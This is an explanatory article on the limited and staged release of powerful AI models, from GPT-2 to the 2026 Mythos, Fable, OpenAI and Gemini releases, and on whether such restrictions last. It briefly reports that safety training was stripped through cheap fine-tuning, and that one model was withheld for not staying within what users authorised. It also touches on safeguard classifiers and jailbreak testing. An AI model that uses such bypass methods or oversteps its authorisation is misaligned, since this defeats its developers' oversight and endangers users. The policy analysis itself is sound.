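# Limited release of first-of-its-kind AI models, and whether temporary restriction becomes lasting control of access

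## What is a limited release, and what is the dispute about?

A limited release makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model available only to users the developer selects, usually companies or researchers who can test the model or use it for protective purposes. If the developer plans to widen access in steps, the limited release is also a staged release. The last step is general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. Developers who hold a model back mostly say they do so because it is dangerous, for example because it can find unknown flaws in software and write the code that exploits them.

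OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has since listed phased access as one example of a safety measure that developers must consider. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises this as starting with registered users and widening access once monitoring after the launch has gone well. The dispute intensified in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that build or maintain important software. Critics objected that a private company was deciding by itself who may use a powerful tool, and some feared that companies would keep restricting access after the emergency had passed.

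### Weights and services

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to answer a user's request. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download it and run the model on their own machines, and the model is called open-weight. The developer can instead keep the file on servers it controls and answer requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model.

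The two differ in how much the developer can still do after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, states that published weights "cannot be recalled". The developer's safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with certain requests, also hold up poorly after publication. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. The developer also can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

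A developer that offers a model as a service can suspend an account, tighten a filter or remove a feature that has caused trouble. It can also start with strict limits, watch what happens and then relax them, which matters just as much for a temporary restriction. Once the developer has released the weights, the only adjustment left is to publish more. Users can sometimes get around a service's protections. Zhan and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also covers, removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, which lets customers retrain a model on their own examples. But a developer can shut off such a feature once someone demonstrates the attack.

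The arrangement depends on the weights staying secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). That paper places releases on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Most of the argument about limited release concerns the middle levels, where even a developer that plans to publish its weights can keep a model for a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access gradually before publishing the weights, so that developers see unexpected uses while they can still change the safeguards.

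### Structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the idea of controlled use through a service and developed the theory behind it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objected that AI researchers treated publication as a question of which information (code, weights, descriptions of methods) to share and which to withhold. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, and that people can use a tool without having its design, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building.

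He argued against sharing information selectively on the grounds that no amount of practical know-how is enough to do good but too little to do harm. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers. They worried about its offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Besides, nobody can take information back, and recipients pass it on.

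Structured access is a controlled interaction meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the controls by modifying or rebuilding the model. Some controls are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. A developer that wants to keep its model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away anyone who hopes to diagnose patients. Procedural controls suit models offered as a service, since the provider sees the requests and can enforce its rules. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI allowed some uses, forbade others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. Rebuilding is harder to stop. A user can train an imitation on the model's answers, a technique now known as distillation, and Shevlane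 suggested limiting the number of queries to counter this.

### Four ways to stage a release

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes access as a combination of what a developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and who the recipient is. A developer can stage a release by relaxing limits on any of the three over time. Kestrel, a model invented for this example, is better than any model on sale at finding flaws in the software of water pumps and electricity substations.

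Kestrel's developer could train it in several sizes, release the smallest first, and study how people use it for some months before releasing the next. OpenAI staged GPT-2 this way, and the method works even with downloadable weights, as long as the developer keeps the larger versions private. But the method is crude, because a small Kestrel is worse at everything, including both finding flaws and writing manuals. Shevlane criticized the GPT-2 release for the same reason and, because OpenAI also had no control over how people modified the model, did not count it as structured access.

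Or the developer could give the full Kestrel only to thirty water and electricity companies, under contract. The companies would look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before attackers get a comparable tool. People in the field call this a head start for defenders. Anthropic followed this plan with Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* announcement describes a "gated research preview" for a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Access can still spread a little beyond the chosen group, since users can share a password or a screen, and as Solaiman notes, the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor that. The developer also has to choose who gets access, and companies left out will want to know why.

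A developer can instead give everyone access to the model but withhold some functions. Any customer could use a chat page to ask Kestrel to explain a flaw, but could not fine-tune the model or have it work unattended for hours on other computers. The developer would then open these functions one at a time. OpenAI did something similar with its image generator DALL·E 2, which it first offered on its own website and opened to other companies' software through an API seven months later.

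The last form uses two versions of one model, both running on the same weights. In the public version of Kestrel, separate AI systems called classifiers inspect requests and flag those that look like preparation for an attack. An older, weaker model then answers the flagged requests, which is called fallback. Verified water companies get Kestrel without these classifiers, through what developers call a trusted access programme. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched such a pair, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Flagged requests to Fable 5 went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the company's early figures.

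Fable 5 went on general sale, which by the usual definition ended the model's limited release. But the capability that had prompted the restriction remained available only to selected users, so the distinction between limited and general release is unclear in this case.

### Why a first-of-its-kind model is a special case

Most new models are slightly better than the ones before, so their developers can draw on what people tried with the predecessor and which filters worked. A first-of-its-kind model has a dangerous or valuable capability that no available model yet has to the same degree, so its developer has no record of misuse to consult and must rely on its own tests and guesses. A limited release adds some evidence, but mostly about legitimate use. Thirty water companies will discover where Kestrel crashes and where it raises false alarms, but they won't show how an extortionist would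 use it. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concedes that a staged release may not reveal every use.

The other peculiarity is that withholding such a model makes a difference only while nothing equal is available. Specialists speak of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. While Kestrel has no equal, its marginal risk may be large. Once a competitor sells an equal model without restrictions, or somebody posts one for download, withholding Kestrel no longer keeps anyone from getting those capabilities. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report from OpenAI, says that the effect of one publication decision often depends on what others decide to publish, and that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did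 not know how soon other laboratories would have something similar.

So a restriction can be justified as protection only until others have an equal model, and the developer does not control when that happens. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) expected many other AI companies to have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Both figures are uncertain. Anthropic was forecasting its own competitors' progress while recruiting partners for an urgent programme, and the report's estimate rests on prominent benchmarks, which may not track skill at breaking into computers. If the figures are roughly right, the protective justification lasts for months. A longer restriction may still have other reasons behind it, such as commercial or legal ones.

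### The Stimson Center's two claims

The worry about power arose as soon as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* named centralised power as one effect of the situation, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, published the fullest statement of the worry on 29 June 2026, in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

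Its commentary concedes that holding Mythos back for a time "may have been the right choice", since it was a "first-of-its-kind model", but warns that the restriction "sets dangerous precedents", which less friendly companies could later exploit to control who gets access to AI and what kinds of answers users receive. A precedent here is an earlier decision that makes a similar later one easier to make or defend.

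The Stimson Center hedges its concession with "may have been", and it thinks Anthropic probably acted in good faith. Its warning concerns what others might do with the example, so good conduct by Anthropic does not refute it. The concession also had support from Simon Willison, a software developer who was not among the users selected for access to Mythos Preview. He found the security risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

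The Stimson Center warns that restricted access concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies and reduces transparency and competition. It adds that restriction works only briefly, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, and that it draws money away from making computer systems more resilient. The first two claims are somewhat in tension. If open models catch up within nine months, nobody can control access to a given capability for long, and the fear of lasting control seems unfounded. Both claims can hold if developers restrict each new model in turn, so that the public never has access to the latest one, or if governments restrict open models as well, which the Stimson Center firmly opposes.

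The warning also bundles three questions, and an answer to one leaves the others open.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped eventually to let its users deploy models of that class. Under that plan, Anthropic might eventually lift the restriction on the model's capabilities, but not on the model itself.

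The dispute is also about who should decide on access. Shevlane foresaw the complaint that structured access centralises power in developers' hands. He replied that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules of access, and that free distribution lets each user use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This seems right, but it defends structured access under outside rules and does little to justify a developer acting without them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users, partly because outside auditors might otherwise fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. If a government made the choice, officials could use reviews and export controls to discipline companies they dislike, as the Stimson Center suspected Washington of doing.

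A model can be available to everyone and still give some users worse answers. Suppose Kestrel's developer opens the model to everyone after five months, but with a filter that sends every question about pumps to the older model. Nobody needs permission any more, yet an independent pump engineer gets worse answers than a water company on the trusted list, and may not know it. The Stimson Center had the launch of Fable 5 in mind. At first, Fable 5 notified users when it switched them to a weaker model for requests about cybersecurity or biology, but not when it did so for suspected distillation. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation switches visible on 11 June, two days after the launch.

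## Which models have been held back, and did the restrictions end?

Developers have lifted most of the restrictions they announced, but usually only in part. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 and had published all of them by November. Anthropic has never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It sold the public a model of the same class nine weeks after announcing the restriction, but it still vets anyone who wants that model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Whether such a restriction has ended depends on whether one counts access to the named model, its general capability, its weights, or the version with fewer safeguards.

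### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to about 1.5 billion. Solaiman and colleagues explained that the company published the smallest and held back the rest because people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and the one with 774 million in August. It published the largest on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

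In August 2019 OpenAI planned to release the largest model "in a few months", but warned that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. Neither stopped the release. Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse, and said OpenAI had learned about good uses of the model and discussed publication norms with its partners.

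OpenAI told VentureBeat in August that it had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2 since February. *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They posted the weights while OpenAI was still withholding its own, and pointed out that delaying a release protects people only if the model is hard to replicate.

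In November OpenAI acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In its final weeks, the restriction therefore served more as a demonstration than as protection, and it then ended completely.

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently, offering it from June 2020 as a service to people it admitted from a waiting list. In November 2021 it dropped the list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. The restriction had lasted about seventeen months, nearly twice as long as the one on GPT-2, and OpenAI ended it without publishing the weights. None of the developers that opened access to restricted models in 2026 has published the weights either.

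### Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model, that it had decided against general availability because of the large increase in capabilities over its previous model. On 7 April it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

Outsiders had few ways to get access to the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud service also offered it, but only to organisations on an initial allow-list, and Amazon's account teams would contact them. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate Anthropic programme.

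Anthropic set no date for wider access but made it conditional on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Outsiders could tell what had to happen before the restriction ended, but Anthropic would judge whether it had happened.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access, so the commonly cited total of about 200 may overstate how many were using the model that week. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It said general access required highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its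 knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

One week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone, saying the new safeguards were robust enough for a general release. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

The statements of 2 June and 9 June are hard to reconcile, but the first suggests a likely explanation. In it, Anthropic wrote that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. By its own account, the safeguards on Fable 5 were not precise. Anthropic said it had tuned them to be cautious, expected them to catch harmless requests, and prioritized a fast and safe release over narrow filters. It therefore seems to have opened access to the model by giving up precision for the time being.

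Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short testing window. This is decent evidence of the safeguards' strength, but it comes from the company that wanted to sell the model. The statement of 2 June gave no indication that the restriction would end a week later.

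Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. It rated Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and charged less than half the price. It also promised a programme through which other security organisations could apply for access. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the programme had no clear timeline.

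The split also meant that Anthropic withheld more. In April it had justified the restriction by citing the danger of cyberattacks, but in June its public model also passed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Anthropic explained that it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky biological research, and that its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed systems built for protein research at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need such predictions, but someone who wants to design a dangerous virus might need them too. Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones.

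Anthropic presented the June launch as what it had hoped for in April, the release of Mythos-level capabilities to all its users. That is fair for most kinds of work, but not for offensive security testing. The April goal was for users to deploy such models "for cybersecurity purposes" as well as for their other benefits, yet in Anthropic's own tests the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. In June, professional security testers got a model that was better at programming, but they were still waiting for access to Mythos-level offensive capabilities.

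### Fable and Mythos since the split

Anthropic has kept Fable on general sale, apart from a suspension of both models that the US government ordered soon after the launch. It released version 5.1 on 1 September and, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), version 5.2 on 9 November. Access to Mythos has widened more slowly and in a different way.

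On 21 August, Anthropic let customers on its Enterprise plans use Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The model scanned code they owned and returned a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Customers could not give it instructions, so they could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm. A customer who receives only a patch has much less opportunity to do so.

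On 6 October the company replaced invitation with application. Security workers could now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
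- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission) and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access adds authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 users in each organisation. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

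The original partners moved into the Specialized tier and, as Anthropic told them, did not need fresh approval for current models.

This did widen access. In April an independent researcher who maintained no open-source project had no way to apply, and by the autumn the same researcher could expect an answer in days. But access to Mythos now allows less than it did. Anthropic expected its April partners to use Mythos Preview for penetration testing, among other things. A researcher with Defense Access has a Mythos-line model but can't use it for penetration testing, which is reserved for a tier open only to organisations. Approved users may also still be refused for work their tier allows, because Anthropic has not finished tuning the filters.

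Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 now cost the same, but Mythos customers need Anthropic's approval and Fable customers don't. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short chunk of text), the same as for Fable 5.2. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 and $125 after the free credits ran out.

The public version has become less restrictive too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it has recovered some of the precision it gave up in June, although no one outside the company has confirmed the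 figures. The filters still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has restricted its specialised models to approved users while selling its general ones widely. In spring 2026 it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security version of its then-current model, to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. It also limited GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to approved customers. By the time Fable 5 came out, reporters saw a strategy common to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called selective access. The companies control their most cyber-capable models and still make money from them.

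The general-purpose models moved quickly from limited to public release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, with the US government approving customers, and released it to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and announced that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

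OpenAI has released its cyber models in stages and only to approved customers. NDTV reported that on 5 November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, to select customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing. All approved Daybreak Red customers were to get the model over the following weeks. Also on 5 November, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer, almost four months after the general GPT-5.6 had reached the public. If OpenAI repeats this with each generation, approved customers as a whole will always be one model behind the select customers, and the public will have none of the cyber models.

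OpenAI also withheld one model from everyone. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it judged not good enough at staying within what a user had authorised. The danger came from the model's own conduct, so limiting access to trusted users would not have solved the problem. Bloomberg (2026) reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but few customers will miss it, since they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and a better model afterwards.

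OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic with that successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. TecAdmin (2026) noted that the model launched with tighter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate security research. Filters on a public model can therefore become stricter as well as looser between versions.

Google has restricted its models more briefly. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with limited initial access, and TecAdmin, which took its dates from the companies' announcements, lists the release date as 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google calls its most capable reasoning model, went to cyber defenders as a preview in late October and to everyone on 10 November. The defenders had access about two weeks before everyone else, compared with nine weeks for the first users of Mythos Preview.

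The table compares these cases. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which no outside user received, and GPT-Rosalind. Of these models, only GPT-2 has published weights, so the last column omits weights and lists what else stayed closed.

| Model | Restricted from | Stated reason | Who had access | Opened to the public | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, automated abuse | Everyone for the smaller versions; research partners for larger ones | In steps, until 5 November 2019 | None of the four versions |
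| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Keeping the ability to stop misuse | Applicants from a waiting list | November 2021 | Uses that OpenAI forbids |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Never; Fable 5, of the same class, on 9 June 2026 | The named model |
| Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 9 June 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Original partners; from October also verified applicants | Not open | Direct use without verification |
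| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Spring 2026 | Misuse for cyberattacks | Vetted users | No general release known | The cyber version |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | Government review before release | Customers approved with the US government | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Cyber, open to all Daybreak Red customers since 5 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | "Critical" cyber rating | A limited set of organisations | Planned for the following days | Advanced cyber functions |
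| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Unclear | Selected early users | 13 October 2026 | Nothing known |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October 2026 | Early access for defenders | Cyber defenders | 10 November 2026 | Nothing known |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | "Critical" cyber rating | Select Daybreak Red customers | Not open | The cyber version |

### Four ways to count an ending

Counting by named model is the simplest method but the least informative, because a developer can keep a model closed permanently without depriving the public of much, or release one under a famous name after removing what made it interesting. GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-5.6 and the two Gemini models all reached the public under the names they had while restricted, but Mythos Preview did not. After the release of version 5.1, mythos.one's unofficial guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* still listed Mythos Preview as a research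 model for the original partners only. By this count, the best-known restriction of 2026 never ended. But Mythos Preview's users could upgrade to a model that was at least as good and much cheaper, so hardly anyone now has a reason to want it.

If one counts general capability instead, the restriction on Mythos ended on 9 June. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without fallback, which were the great majority. The two remain close in version 5.2, where Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, according to Anthropic's own table. Since June, programmers and financial analysts have had nearly everything the original partners had. The remaining limits affect some users much more than others, because sessions with fallback are a small share of the total but may be most of a virologist's or penetration tester's sessions.

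General access also came with a condition. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety monitoring, including traffic from business customers. Many companies will not mind, but a hospital or law firm with strict duties of confidentiality might have been unable to use Fable 5. Anthropic has since softened the rule, and according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, eligible customers can continue to use the model without this storage until a new monitoring system is ready.

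If ending a restriction means publishing the model's weights, only the restriction on GPT-2 ended. TecAdmin lists eight flagship models that American and Chinese companies released in November 2026, and nobody can download any of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not offered to publish these weights, so withholding them doesn't break a promise. Publishing weights matters because other kinds of access can be withdrawn. Fable 5 customers, for example, temporarily lost access in June.

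It is least clear whether the restrictions have ended for models released with fewer safeguards. No developer has opened one to unverified users, but eligibility has widened from the staff of about 50 organisations to, in principle, any security worker with a passport, a paid plan and a plausible description of their job. Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without verification through Claude Security, though they cannot prompt it directly. This still meets the definition of a limited release because Anthropic decides who gets access. In practice, it now resembles a licence that most qualified people could obtain, at least for the lowest tier.

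### How firm is the pattern?

These cases suggest that developers tend to release a model's general capabilities to the public within weeks or months, but keep restricting access to the version with fewer safeguards. The public waited nine months for the largest GPT-2 and seventeen months for open sign-up to GPT-3. In 2026, it waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, thirteen days each for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon, and about two weeks for Gemini 4 Carbon.

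These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are not independent. All the restrictions of 2026 come from three companies that compete for the same customers, and most concern the same capability. Once Anthropic had sold Fable 5 to everyone, OpenAI would have lost business by holding back a comparable model for long. The companies may have lifted restrictions quickly as much because of competition as because they judged that the danger had passed. A company with a clear lead might behave differently. Anthropic came closest to having such a lead in April, when it imposed the longest wait of the year.

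Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to everyone because its filters withheld the dangerous cyber functions separately. Had the filters failed their tests, it would presumably have kept the whole model restricted for longer. The quick release of general capability therefore doesn't mean that the cyber functions will soon follow. If anything, a good filter eases the pressure on the developer to release them, because most customers already have what they wanted and have stopped complaining.

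It is too early to call the restriction on Mythos Preview permanent. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, and by early December the company had kept the less guarded version closed to the general public for eight months. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-3 lasted 17 months.

The best evidence that restricted access may last comes from Anthropic's other models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no safeguards that block cybersecurity requests, but later Opus models have them. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to rediscover 1,829 known software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3% of them, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mediasat points to a footnote in which Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 roughly level with Mythos 5.2 on its other cyber tests. So by the autumn, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work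 had a capability that was exceptional in April, and Anthropic responded by requiring verification for the cyber functions of Opus and Sonnet as well. It says the same programme will cover new models.

Anthropic can defend this by arguing that attackers still can't get an equal tool elsewhere. Its published comparison with OpenAI doesn't settle whether that is true, because each company used its own set of tasks. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a cyberattack test, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. The restriction began with one exceptional model and now applies to a function across a range of products. It would clearly end if the companies sold older cyber models without verifying customers. OpenAI didn't go that far when it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber in November, and Anthropic still required verification for Mythos 5.1 in December.

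## Why restrict a new model at all, and for how long?

The argument for holding a model back is that attackers can use a new hacking tool the day it comes out, while defenders with the same tool still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. A head start lets defenders do some of this work before the attacks begin. This justifies some delay, but it is hard to decide how much.

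### The argument for a delay

The argument for restriction starts from the fact that skill with software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that a break-in requires finding a weakness in a program and developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Defenders benefit from finding weaknesses, and also from developing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves programmers from chasing false alarms. A developer that trained its model to be bad at exploits would therefore also make it a worse tool for defence.

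Software flaws take time to fix. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck in cybersecurity was now verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws that models like Mythos can find. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix before they publish the details (Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). A fix protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was, so people who update late can end up in more danger than before.

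Release is also hard to undo, especially for open-weight models. A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't recover what thieves have already copied.

If all this is right, a delay can reduce the total harm, provided that defenders use it. If a developer withheld its model from everyone, defenders would have little more than a warning while rivals built their own versions. Defenders therefore need access to the model before others get it. The first companies with access to Mythos Preview did use the time. Mosk estimates that they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed.

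### Differential access and adaptation buffers

Policy researchers call this strategy differential access and distinguish three approaches. Developers can promote access to a low-risk capability by publishing it or even paying defenders to adopt it. They can manage access to a riskier one by verifying users and monitoring what they do. For the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give anyone the offensive power of a state, they can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. The choice also depends on how securely the user can handle the tool and how many other people rely on the user's work. Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because attackers may steal the model or build something similar.

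Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first users through Project Glasswing, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calls a differential access programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic was close to denying access by default in April and had moved to managed access by October. By the same logic, developers should promote access once open-weight models match the restricted model, because withholding it then mostly hurts defenders.

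Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, puts more weight on how society uses the time. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* explains her term "adaptation buffers" as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. Society needs this time to build resilience against misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner presents making the most of these buffers as a more realistic and less authoritarian strategy than nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading at all. It follows that releasing a first-of-its-kind model to everyone at once wastes the buffer.

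*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons not to rely on restriction alone. Controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it impedes good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends complementing restriction with adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. By this definition, the lasting value of a delay comes from the adaptation that defenders do during it. Keeping Mythos Preview away from extortionists limits diffusion, which protects people only until the extortionists get an equally capable model. If defenders repair a web browser in the meantime, that is adaptation, and the repair still works afterwards.

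There is also an economic argument for gradual adoption that applies even if the delay gives defenders no advantage. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that releasing a model would do good worth 20, and a 10% chance that it would do harm worth 100. The expected value of releasing now is 18 minus 10, or 8, so release looks right. But suppose a month of limited use would reveal which case is true and reduce the expected value by 2. The developer could then release the model only if it is harmless, and the expected value of waiting is 18 minus 2, or 16.

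Waiting is better here because the developer learns from the trial and couldn't reverse a bad release. Waiting is worth less if the developer can withdraw the model quickly, since a bad release would then do less harm. It is also worth less if the developer learns little from the trial, which is a real possibility when all the early users are trustworthy.

### A rule for when to stop

A developer that accepts these arguments still has to decide when to release. The rule in this example is only an illustration. Take Kestrel again, the invented model that finds software flaws. At the start of each month, its developer decides whether to hold it back for another month, and does so while

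(1 − q) × L > B

L is the loss attackers with Kestrel would cause that month if the developer released it. A share of that loss, q, would happen anyway, because attackers could use other models that already have the same capability. Only the remainder counts against release. B is the benefit the public forgoes during the month, such as the work engineers could have done with Kestrel.

Suppose L starts at 100 and falls by 20% a month as the water and electricity companies repair their systems, while q starts at 0 and rises by 0.15 a month as rivals catch up. The table shows the developer's decision for two values of B.

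| Months held so far | L | q | (1 − q) × L | Decision if B = 25 | Decision if B = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Hold | Hold |
| 1 | 80 | 0.15 | 68 | Hold | Hold |
| 2 | 64 | 0.30 | 44.8 | Hold | Release |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.45 | 28.2 | Hold | |
| 4 | 41 | 0.60 | 16.4 | Release | |

The developer releases Kestrel after four months if B is 25, but after two if B is 45, because a higher B means the public loses more by waiting.

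Both repairs and competition shorten the delay. If B was 25 and the companies repaired nothing, so that L stayed at 100, rivals' progress alone would end the restriction after five months. If rivals never caught up, repairs alone would end it after seven months.

A restriction can also last so long that it does more harm than no restriction would. With B at 25, a four-month restriction prevents a loss of 241 and causes the public a loss of 100. Each month after that causes more loss than it prevents. Over a year, the restriction would prevent a loss of 268 and cause one of 300, so the developer would have done better to release Kestrel on the first day.

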